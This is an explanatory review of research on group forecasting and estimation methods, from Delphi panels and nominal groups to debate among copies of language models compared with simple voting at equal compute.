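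Dalkey also cited a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. Teams that used four Delphi rounds were more accurate than teams that could work however they liked on 13 of the indicators, and less accurate on 2. All the teams then met to discuss some of the indicators. The discussion made the Delphi teams' forecasts worse in 7 of 9 cases but improved the other teams' forecasts in 6 of 9. Discussion may therefore harm good forecasts more than poor ones, though 18 cases are too few to be sure.

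### What the 1999 review counted

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews the experimental evidence. It compares Delphi panels with statistical groups, in which researchers combine estimates that members make without conferring, and with interacting groups, which hold an ordinary discussion.

| Compared with | Delphi more accurate | Tied | Delphi less accurate |
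|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Interacting groups | 5 studies | 2 | 1 |

Earlier research found no consistent evidence that Delphi is better than other structured procedures. A later experiment, *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, found Delphi more accurate than a simple average.

If Delphi and simple averaging were equally good, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time. Delphi's advantage is therefore probably real, unless researchers were less likely to publish unfavourable results. But a count of studies treats a narrow win the same as a wide one, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a Delphi panel gains. It also doesn't show whether the gain came from the feedback or from a second try.

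Many Delphi experiments have also been too small to detect modest effects. Bolger and colleagues calculated that a traditional comparison of panels of five and nine people needs 60 panels of each size, or 840 people. They knew of only two studies that had directly tested the effect of panel size, one with at most seven observations for each size and the other with a single panel of each size.

Rowe and Wright also warned that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs from the original. Delphi was designed for experts who give reasons for their opinions and criticise each other's reasoning. Most of Dalkey's students saw no reasons for the other panellists' answers and could not look anything up. They were most accurate on almanac questions when they had about 30 seconds to answer, which would be too short for forecasting a new technology.

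The differences could bias the tally in either direction. Experts may each know something the others don't, so they would have more to learn from an exchange than the students did. But experts with the same training may share a mistaken assumption, which an exchange among them would not correct. The tally therefore supports the simplified procedure on laboratory tasks more firmly than it supports Delphi as organisations use it. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, reports that there were few validation studies and that these often did not describe the relevant conditions.

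### The critics and their opponents

The best-known attack on Delphi came from within RAND, in Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman judged the method by professional standards for opinion questionnaires and scientific standards for experiments on people. He examined how Delphi studies sampled participants, used experts and interpreted their findings, and concluded that the conventional method was unreliable and had no scientific validation. He thought Delphi might be useful as an informal way to explore ideas, but for anything else he wanted researchers to replace it with rigorous questionnaires and experiments.

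Woudenberg, in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991), found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments. He attributed its consensus mainly to pressure to conform, which came from the group statistic that panellists received between rounds.

Rowe and Wright's tally counts against Woudenberg's verdict on accuracy, at least where the alternative is a simple average or an open discussion. Woudenberg's account of consensus is harder to dismiss, since Dalkey's data show students moving towards the median much more strongly than towards the truth. But moving towards the median is not always harmful conformity. A student who knows little about telephones in Africa has good reason to move towards the median of 20 other estimates, which is usually more accurate than a single guess. The group loses information only when people who know more also move towards the median.

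Defenders of Delphi reply that many of the unfavourable results came from faulty versions of the method, with unqualified participants and no exchange of reasons. This is a fair point about any single failure, but the favourable studies often used the same simplified versions, so discounting the failures for this reason means discounting many of the successes too. Dalkey's controlled test of exchanging reasons also weakens the reply, because the fuller procedure did no better than the simplified one.

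### Who changes their mind?

Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) asked whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or simply induces consensus. They examined which panellists changed their forecasts of Australian rules football. Panellists were more likely to change a forecast if they had little confidence in it or were in the minority.

Neither tendency guarantees better forecasts. Unconfident panellists are sometimes right, and a minority that gives way only moves towards the forecast the majority already held.

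Some of the football panellists received the others' reasons along with the numbers. Better reasons tended to go with more accurate forecasts, so the panellists could have used them to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Yet adding the reasons had little effect on the final forecasts.

Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, suggest an explanation from social psychology. Anonymity removes some of the pressures of a meeting, but panellists may still take others' confidence as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise. They may also give too much weight to agreement.

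In 2023, Bolger and colleagues published a larger controlled experiment that did not require assembling real panels. They first collected answers and reasons from 30 people on ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Another 252 people then answered the questions alone. For each question, they then saw between 6 and 18 of the collected answers with reasons, and could revise their own. Two thirds of the answers shown to each participant disagreed with that participant's initial answer.

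Participants changed at most just over one answer in ten, even though between 20% and 50% of the first answers were wrong on nine of the ten questions. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out. Unlike in the football study, unconfident participants were no more likely to change their answers. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more than other people's.

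The design isolates the effect of reasons by making the majority uninformative. In a real panel, the majority's answer is some evidence about the truth. Here the majority opposed people who were right just as much as people who were wrong, so following it could not help on average. Participants could improve only by recognising the better reasons, and on the whole they didn't. Bolger and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions also leave no room for the small adjustments possible with numerical estimates.

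### When agreement is the aim

Many Delphi panels in medicine cannot be tested this way, because nobody knows the right answers. *Consensus methods for medical and health services research* recommends such panels for questions where scientific evidence is missing or contradictory. It distinguishes how far each expert agrees with a statement, such as that a treatment suits a certain type of patient, from how far the experts agree with one another. If every expert rates the statement 2 out of 9, they agree with one another that the treatment is unsuitable.

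A panel may aim only to measure how much the experts already agree, or it may try to resolve their differences, in which case agreement is part of the purpose. A hospital may need one shared rule even if two rules are equally defensible, and clinicians may be more willing to follow a rule that their colleagues helped to write. These are good reasons to seek agreement, but they do not make the agreed rule more likely to be medically correct.

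The layout of the questionnaire can also affect how much opinions change. In a real Delphi study, Meijering and Tobi (2018) randomly assigned experts to receive feedback with or without their own earlier ratings. Those who did not see their earlier ratings changed their opinions more often. Both groups had the same access to the panel's opinions, so the difference cannot come from what the experts learned about one another's views. Some may have forgotten their earlier rating and given a slightly different one.

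*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) provides a tool for designing a panel and for judging the quality of a finished one. Careful design and reporting make it easier to see how a panel reached its ratings. To find out whether the second round improved them, researchers would need to compare both the first and last ratings with evidence from outside the panel, such as a later clinical trial.

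## What do nominal groups and open discussion add?

Unlike Delphi panels, nominal groups let members talk, but only between two periods of private work. Open meetings often have no private work. Experiments found only small differences in accuracy between these methods, although participants prefer methods that let them talk. Dalkey's students did slightly better when they answered by questionnaire than when they met face to face, and Rowe and Wright's tally favours Delphi over open discussion, but neither comparison included nominal groups.

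### The experiments of the 1970s

Gustafson, Shukla, Delbecq and Walster (1973) asked people to judge how likely it was that a person of a given height or weight was a man or a woman. These judgments have correct values, so the researchers could measure accuracy. Some people worked alone, while others worked in open discussions, Delphi groups or nominal groups. Members of the nominal groups estimated alone, discussed the question and then estimated alone again, a procedure called estimate-talk-estimate. The nominal groups were more accurate than both the open discussions and the Delphi groups. The Delphi groups' second estimates were no better than their first and sometimes worse.

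In the doctoral dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) notes that people working alone gave only one estimate, while the groups did the task several times. A second try could therefore explain the groups' advantage over individuals, but not why nominal groups beat Delphi groups, since members of both estimated more than once. Later studies did not replicate the nominal groups' advantage over Delphi. Fischer (1981) found no difference in accuracy between nominal groups, Delphi and open meetings, and Boje and Murnighan (1982) found none between nominal groups and Delphi.

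Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) used a different kind of task, asking groups to draw up a job description for dormitory counsellors. They measured how many ideas each group produced and how satisfied its members were. Members of nominal groups were the most satisfied, and satisfaction differed little between Delphi and open discussion. Neither measure assesses accuracy. The number of duties a group lists, for example, does not show whether they are the right ones.

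### Four methods on the same ten questions

Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong ran a broader test of accuracy in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and gave every group the same ten questions. One question was what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, given that the figure was 4.1% in 1900.

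The face-to-face groups talked until they had an answer. The nominal groups made estimates, talked, and then estimated again. The Delphi groups exchanged estimates and comments by computer over two rounds. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts that paid out according to the correct answer, and the last price served as the group's estimate.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Gain over members' own first estimates | Gain over the mean of those estimates |
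|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.54 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 3.10 | 0.41 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 3.05 | 0.17 |
| Face-to-face meeting | 7.21 | – | – |

The overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. The last two columns are more informative because they separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of interacting. (For the markets, they cover only the six groups whose members made estimates before trading.) The Delphi answers were 3.60 points closer to the truth than the members' own first estimates, but only 0.54 points closer than the mean of those estimates, so averaging alone would have produced most of the gain.

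Only Delphi's gain over the mean was statistically significant. Graefe and Armstrong compared the median of the last estimates with the mean of the first ones, so some of that gain could come from switching to a median rather than from the exchange.

The nominal groups' average gain was small, but their results varied widely by question. They beat the mean of their first estimates by 8.8 points on a question about motor vehicle production, but did 5.0 points worse on one about households with personal computers. Delphi's largest gain was 3.6 points and its largest loss was 2.1. Talking seems to have moved the groups' estimates further than writing did, though not reliably towards the truth.

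The students probably had much the same general knowledge, so they had little to learn from one another. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to have a larger advantage if each member knew something different, for example if a group choosing a location for a new shop had one expert who knew about rents and another who knew about traffic. They also expected open meetings to do worse in organisations, where junior staff may hesitate to contradict a manager.

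Participants rated nominal groups highest for cooperation, satisfaction and effectiveness, and face-to-face meetings second. They liked prediction markets least and found them by far the hardest to use. The Delphi groups were the most confident in their answers, and the face-to-face groups the least. In this experiment, ranking the methods by confidence gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy, but ranking them by satisfaction did not. An organisation that chooses a method because its staff enjoy it may get wider acceptance of the result, but has no reason to expect a better estimate.

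### Does seeing other estimates hurt the group?

A conversation conveys numbers, reasons and social pressure all at once. Two well-known experiments isolated the numbers and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve. Each student sat in a cubicle and made five estimates of each of six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Between estimates, the students saw the group's mean on two questions, everyone's estimates on two others, and no one else's answers on the remaining two. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing.

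When students saw the others' answers, their estimates converged sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. To measure this, Lorenz and colleagues counted the estimates below the truth and those above it, and took the smaller number. In a group of twelve, this number is 6 if the truth is in the middle and 0 if everyone is too high or everyone is too low. It was about one lower when students saw the others' answers than when they didn't. The students nevertheless became more confident.

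As in Dalkey's panels, a narrow range became a poorer sign of accuracy, but that does not mean that the estimates became worse. For any set of estimates,

group's squared error = average member's squared error − variance

where the variance is the average squared distance from the group's mean. The three forecasters who estimated 80, 100 and 150 when the true value was 120 have a group error of 100, an average member's error of 967 and a variance of 867. If each moves halfway to the mean, the three figures become 100, 317 and 217. The variance has fallen by 650, and so has the average member's error.

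If estimates in the Zurich groups converged while the group error stayed the same, the average student must also have become more accurate. Becker cites a reanalysis by Farrell (2011) that confirmed this.

The group's error even fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean, but Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the skewed distribution of the guesses. The true number of murders was 198. The students' first estimates had an ordinary mean of 838, because a few were enormous, and a geometric mean of 174, which the researchers used as the group's answer. Students who raised their estimates after seeing the inflated ordinary mean would bring the geometric mean closer to the truth without knowing any more about the number of murders.

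The lack of a clear gain surprised researchers who knew the Delphi literature. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) contrasts this result with a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl, in which estimates were more accurate with feedback, either statistics or arguments, than without it.

### The Pennsylvania experiment

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) did report a gain for groups in the network experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. People in groups of 40 each gave three estimates of quantities in pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. In decentralised networks, each person saw the average estimate of four others before revising. In centralised networks, 39 people saw only the estimate of one central person, who saw the average of theirs. Control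 groups revised without seeing anyone else's estimates, which makes them a reflection control.

In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the average person's error fell by 23%. The error of the group's mean estimate fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it improved in 12 of 13 trials. In the control groups, individual error fell by 3% and the group's answer did not significantly improve, so answering a second time cannot explain the networks' improvement.

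The median improved too, but this is weaker evidence that the groups used what their members knew. On most questions that asked for a count or a price, convergence on the mean would have moved the median toward the correct answer anyway.

The mean probably improved because people with accurate first estimates, like Dalkey's holdouts, changed them less and so had more influence on the group. They changed them less partly because they tended to be closer to the average they saw and had less distance to move. But when Becker and colleagues controlled for that distance, people with larger initial errors still tended to make larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.25. The groups where this pattern was strongest also improved the most.

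In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central person's first estimate. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that estimate pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled it away. Over all trials, accuracy did not reliably improve. The central person did not have to be accurate to help. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central estimate of 120 is twice as far off as the group's mean, but it still pulls the group up towards the truth.

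The Zurich groups were also decentralised, since everyone in a group saw the same information about everyone else, so the difference in networks does not explain why they failed to improve. Becker ran simulations with the Zurich data and concluded that the experiment was too small to detect a gain. This is plausible, since the Pennsylvania gain was only about a tenth of the initial error. The two experiments also used different questions and averages. In both, seeing other estimates made people converge and made the average person more accurate, and neither found that it made decentralised groups less accurate.

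### Who has influence?

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, describe exactly how far a group's mean moves when people average what they see:

change in the mean / initial standard deviation = *c* × *r*

Here *c* measures how unequal the members' influence is (its standard deviation divided by its mean), and *r* is the correlation between members' influence and their first estimates. If everyone has equal influence, *c* is zero and the mean estimate does not change.

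When the three forecasters gave half their weight to the one who estimated 80, their mean fell from 110 to 102.5. Here *c* is 0.35 and *r* is −0.72; *r* is negative because the lowest estimate has the most influence. Multiplying their product, −0.25, by the initial standard deviation of 29.4 gives the fall of 7.5.

Giving a group's accurate members the most influence may not move the group's mean, because those members are often already close to it. Pilgrim and Becker therefore separate the influence of accurate members, which they call calibration, from the influence of members near the mean, which they call herding. The mean moves towards the truth only if calibration outweighs herding. Too much calibration can also do harm, because even the most accurate member may be less accurate than the group's mean.

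Individual members are much more likely to improve than the group as a whole. The average member becomes more accurate even when the group gets worse, provided that the group's squared error rises by less than the variance of the estimates falls. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 cases of a group estimating a quantity, taken from six earlier papers. The spread of estimates fell in 90% of the cases, and individuals usually became more accurate even when the group did not. Participants and organisers can therefore form different impressions of the same meeting.

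In an open discussion, nobody decides in advance how much influence each person will have. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that informal discussion works like a centralised network, because talkative or persuasive people gain influence. Their influence is a disadvantage if they are no better informed than the rest, but it does not always make the group less accurate.

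*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Centralised influence gave better results when the first estimates included a long tail of very high guesses, and decentralised influence did better when the estimates were more symmetrical. A few very high guesses can badly distort an equally weighted average, as they did in the Zurich murder question. A randomly chosen central person probably did not make one of those guesses, so giving that person extra weight limits the distortion. A median or geometric mean of the private estimates would also limit it, without making the outcome depend on who leads the conversation.

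Discussion can also change the order of people's opinions, as well as pull them towards an average. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two large online events in which small groups discussed policies for virtual worlds and for AI. Discussion changed how participants ranked from least to most in favour of a proposal more than repeating the survey did, on 97% of the questions in one event and 93% in the other. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way to the mean, the ranking would have stayed the same.

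The participants had also read briefing material and heard from experts, so discussion was not the only possible cause. Their opinions had no correct answers, and a change of order could mean learning or confusion. Members of the control groups neither read the material nor joined a discussion, yet their answers moved closer together between the two surveys, so a rise in agreement after discussion does not necessarily result from it.

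### Private work, exchange or a private final answer?

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), described by Hanea and colleagues in 2017, combines all three steps. Each expert researches a question and makes a private estimate. The experts then compare their estimates and discuss why they differ, with a facilitator, before each makes a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the experts do not have to agree. A test of the protocol would need a reflection control like the one in Pennsylvania to show that the discussion itself helps.

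Private first estimates have the strongest support. They give the group several separate attempts at the question, and averaging them accounted for most of the improvement over individuals in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment.

The exchange itself adds less for the group, and its benefit depends on informed people keeping their views. It helps individual members more, and a single exchange may be enough for them. In two experiments, Stern (2017) found that one group interaction lastingly improved people's own numerical estimates, apparently by giving them a better idea of the plausible range.

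The case for a private final answer rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence. In the Pennsylvania study, accurate people could keep their estimates while others moved, which improved the group's mean. In a meeting that has to agree on one number, they would have to persuade everyone else or give way. Graefe and Armstrong's nominal groups had a lower average error than their face-to-face groups, but the nominal groups made private estimates both before and after the discussion. To isolate the effect of the private final answer, an experiment would have to start every group with private estimates and the same discussion, then ask half the groups for one agreed answer and the other half for private estimates.

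## Does debate between language models beat a simple vote?

Debate usually beats a single model that answers once. It usually ties with or loses to a vote over independent answers that use about as much compute, and most of the reported wins over such a vote are only one or two points. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models or commercial models from 2024.

Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that copies of a model answered more accurately after a debate than a single copy did, and that accuracy rose with more copies and more rounds. Their usual debate runs the model six times per question. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) that the early work did not compare debate with single-agent methods given the same computing budget. Huang and colleagues made such a comparison on school mathematics in 2024, and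 debate did no better than a vote.

### Debate against step-by-step prompting

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate frameworks on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each framework ran the model about six times per question, while the main baseline ran it once, with an instruction to think step by step.

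The four models and nine benchmarks make 36 settings. The method of Du and colleagues was significantly better than the baseline in 5 of them and significantly worse in 15. AgentVerse, which assigns roles to suit the task, was also significantly better in 5, ChatEval in 4, and Exchange-of-Thought in 2. Multi-Persona, in which two agents argue opposite sides before a judge, was significantly better in none and significantly worse in 28.

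These results for GPT-4o-mini show why earlier researchers had reason to be optimistic:

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU (exam questions) | MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 65.3 | 58.1 | 91.1 | 71.7 | 66.7 |
| One step-by-step answer | 80.7 | 62.8 | 93.6 | 72.9 | 78.1 |
| Vote over step-by-step answers | 82.1 | 66.3 | 95.7 | 74.0 | – |
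| Debate (Du and colleagues' method) | 74.7 | 62.8 | 94.9 | 75.4 | 68.1 |

Debate beats a direct answer on all five, but on MMLU a single added instruction helps more than debate does. The vote beat this form of debate on six of the seven benchmarks where voting is possible. The exception was MATH. (Programming has no vote because two correct programs need not be identical.)

The test was somewhat unfair to debate. The baseline prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, but the prompts for Du and colleagues' debate method did not, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding it improved debate. Zhang and colleagues also write that the debate method lost to step-by-step prompting on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but in their own figures it was ahead on GSM8K and MATH and level on MMLU-Pro.

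### A vote over the debaters' first answers

Choi and colleagues took the simple vote from the debate itself to avoid differences in prompts. Five copies of a model answered each question, and they compared a vote over these first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
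| Vote over the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

With both models, a vote on the agents' first answers improves on a single agent by more than debate does, which is consistent with the martingale theorem. It is less clear whether debate also lowered accuracy. For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from an arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate reduced this to 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote and the two-round debate both average about 73%, and debate is ahead on four. For Llama, the vote is ahead on five of the seven benchmarks and still leads by an average of 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded.

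A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave a similar result on school mathematics. One agent scored 75.7%, the vote 94.3% and the two-round debate 94.0%.

### What if the models revise alone?

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of debate from the effect of a second try. Ten copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence levels and shortened reasoning. In the reflection control, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether the content of the messages mattered. All three conditions ended with a vote.

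GSM-Hard consists of school mathematics problems with large, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard of exam questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting.

| Accuracy (%) | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
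| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Revising alone did better than debate in all six rows, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The evidence is strongest for Qwen on GSM-Hard, where the researchers used 1,017 problems. The other rows rest on 100 questions each, and neither Llama difference is statistically significant. Ministral's large drop under debate on GSM-Hard is also misleading, because replies were limited to 350 tokens and Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the drop to replies that were cut off before giving a readable answer.

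Qwen's result on GSM-Hard shows why the choice of baseline matters. At least one of the ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so a vote over them could not have scored higher. Debate reached 58.8%, at least 19 points above the vote. But revising without debate scored slightly higher than debate, so the gain came from the second try. The prompt limited reasoning to about four lines, and revision probably gave the model room to finish its calculations.

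Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways in which contact with other agents does harm. One is "sycophantic conformity", in which agents adopt the group's most common answer whether or not it is right. Qwen's copies did this 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard. On average, 90.1% of the copies agreed on an answer after debate, compared with 81.7% when each copy revised its answer alone, but the debating groups were right less often.

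"Contextual fragility" occurs when reading other agents' replies disrupts an agent's own correct reasoning. On GSM-Hard, copies of Qwen lost 6.9% of their correct answers this way and copies of Ministral lost 70%, though the limit on reply length probably inflated the Ministral figure.

"Consensus collapse" means that at least one agent has the right answer but the vote selects another. The share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly exceeded the vote's accuracy by as much as 32.3 points. Consensus collapse is the least convincing of the three, because a right answer somewhere in the group may be a lucky guess. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. On GSM-Hard, the gap was also wider for Qwen and Llama when they revised alone than when they debated, so debate cannot be its main cause.

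### Comparisons at equal cost

Giving debate and voting the same number of answers still favours debate, because debaters also read one another's replies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers a debate could pay for. Suppose *K* agents each answer *T* times. Reading the question takes *c* tokens and writing a reply takes ℓ. Each time an agent revises, it also reads *K* − 1 replies of ℓ tokens, so the debate costs

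*KT*(*c* + ℓ) + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)ℓ

An independent answer costs *c* + ℓ. Dividing the first cost by the second gives

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

where *r* is the written share of an independent answer's tokens. If *r* is one half, three agents that answer twice cost as much as nine independent answers, not six. Five agents that answer three times cost as much as 35.

Reading other agents' replies can also use up tokens that an agent needs for its own reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) proves, under the assumptions of its model, that a vote is at least as accurate as debate at the same token budget unless the replies raise the accuracy an agent can reach. To beat a vote, debate therefore has to gain more accuracy from the replies than it loses by using tokens to read them.

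Debate did not beat a simple vote in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions, with each copy answering every question three times. They got 56.7% right and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% right and used about 14,000 tokens per question. The estimated difference is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so debate could still have a small advantage.

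Debate had a much larger effect on agreement. After debate, all five copies gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. When the copies read messages about other questions instead of one another's replies, accuracy was 55.0%, only slightly lower than in the real debate.

Other comparisons with similar computing budgets gave similar results. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which covers 23 models, debates in which three agents answered three times each had no advantage over a vote among nine answers. The debates corrected more mistakes than they introduced, but the extra votes achieved as much without any exchange between agents. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tested the newer Qwen3.5-9B on six benchmarks where every agent had the same information. Debate never beat a vote with the same computing budget on any of them.

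Iterative critique does no better in these tests. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), repeated sampling beat both Self-Refine and Reflexion, which adds a memory of past failures, when each method used the same number of tokens. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the experiments by Wunderlich and colleagues, a model did worse when it repeatedly refined its own answer than when it answered once, step by step.

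Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies of multi-agent systems. The system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it no longer won when compared with a vote or similar baseline. Against baselines with several samples or a matched budget, the systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and were ahead in only about a quarter of comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures do not represent the whole literature. The audits include those by Zhang, Choi and their colleagues, so the reanalysis is not independent evidence.

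### Where debate comes out ahead

Wunderlich and colleagues found that debate had a small advantage over voting with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They compared many configurations on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and estimated running time instead of counting tokens. Among configurations that took up to about 20 times as long as one step-by-step answer, the best vote scored 68.7% and the best debate 70.0%. Mixture-of-agents, in which further copies of the model merge earlier replies into new ones, reached 71.4%.

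The choice of compute measure may explain part of the disagreement with other studies, because models read text much faster than they write it. The gap between debate and voting is only 13 questions, and the researchers picked the best of several configurations for each method, so chance alone could have produced it.

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 13 datasets with nine models. On the seven text datasets, Du and colleagues' debate method beat a vote over five answers by 0.5 to 1.3 points with four models and scored 0.2 points lower with a fifth. Batra and colleagues likewise found a gain of about one point over voting. But the debates in *M3MAD-Bench* used six answers, plus the tokens needed to read them, so they took considerably more compute than the vote.

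On the six datasets with images, debate beat the vote by about 2 to 5 points. Much of this lead comes from a weak baseline, because the vote used step-by-step answers, which did badly on some image questions. On one set of medical image questions, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.4% with a direct answer, 42.6% with debate and 27.0% with the vote.

Li and colleagues also examined 100 failed debates by hand. They attributed 65 to "collective delusion", in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes, and 17 to "selection failure", in which a right answer appears but the final step doesn't select it. The other 18 were cases of "incorrect conformity", in which an agent gives up a right answer to join a wrong consensus, or "context degradation", in which the discussion becomes repetitive or loses its format. The sample cannot show how often debate caused the error because it contains only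 failures, and a vote would also fail if the agents started with the same wrong answer.

*MADIAVE* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for debate at an equal number of model calls. When inferring unstated product attributes, two GPT-4o debaters that answered five times each were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a vote over ten answers. The debate used more tokens because the agents also had to read each other's answers.

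Agents' roles can matter too. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B roles such as doctor and psychologist, the agents scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds of debate and 82.4% with a vote. On school mathematics, a team whose roles included mathematician, lawyer and economist scored 80.3% after debate, far below its 93.7% with a vote.

Whether mixing different models helps also depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that debates mixing GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% and 69.9% for debates among copies of a single model. But one step-by-step answer from GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks.

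### Were the debates badly designed?

Defenders of debate argue that these tests used poor designs. In 2024, Smit and colleagues compared debate systems with other methods, mainly on medical questions. They found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, but that some systems improved after tuning. A debate system that does worse than self-consistency with its default settings might therefore beat it with better ones.

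Small design details can matter. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that placing the agents with correct answers last raised accuracy by more than 20 points in some tests with small models. This ordering requires knowing the correct answer in advance. Their practical version, which puts the most common answer last, produced smaller gains, such as two points for GPT-4o-mini.

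Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to the agents' goals. They asked pairs of different models to find errors in another model's work. The two models often missed different errors, so a judge that always recognised which model was right would have made 18–77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone. Debaters that sought consensus did not achieve this improvement and performed close to the pair's average. A protocol that asked debaters to add missing evidence did better than voting at the same token budget.

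These results show that the failure of one debate design does not rule out others. But tuning can also make a design look better than it is. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search among 20 multi-agent designs, none of which had a real advantage. Failing to account for the search produced a false claim of success 24.6% of the time. A fair test requires choosing the design on one set of questions and comparing it with voting on another.

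### More rounds or more agents?

Adding agents usually helps more than adding rounds. Wunderlich and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to four agents and then fell. Extra rounds reduced accuracy with two agents and had no noticeable effect with more. On a different benchmark and with a smaller model, extra rounds sometimes helped, but in the best debates each agent still answered only twice.

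Most of the benefit of debate appears in the first exchange. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, one exchange raised the accuracy of ten mixed teams from 84.6% to 87.2%, and further exchanges added nothing. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy fell between the second and fifth rounds with both models. After one exchange, each agent has read every argument in the group, so later rounds may add little.

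Adding agents would help a simple vote as well as a debate, and the gains can be uneven. As Li and colleagues increased the number of agents from two to six, accuracy on competition mathematics went from 53.4% to 55.8%, back to 53.4%, then to 57.0% and 56.6%.

*MADIAVE* is an exception to the general pattern. With the total fixed at ten model calls, two agents that each answered five times were more accurate than five agents that each answered twice (87.9% against 86.2%).

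### Would stronger models debate better?

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Most used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which may be poor at recognising a sound argument. A stronger model might make better use of another agent's reply.

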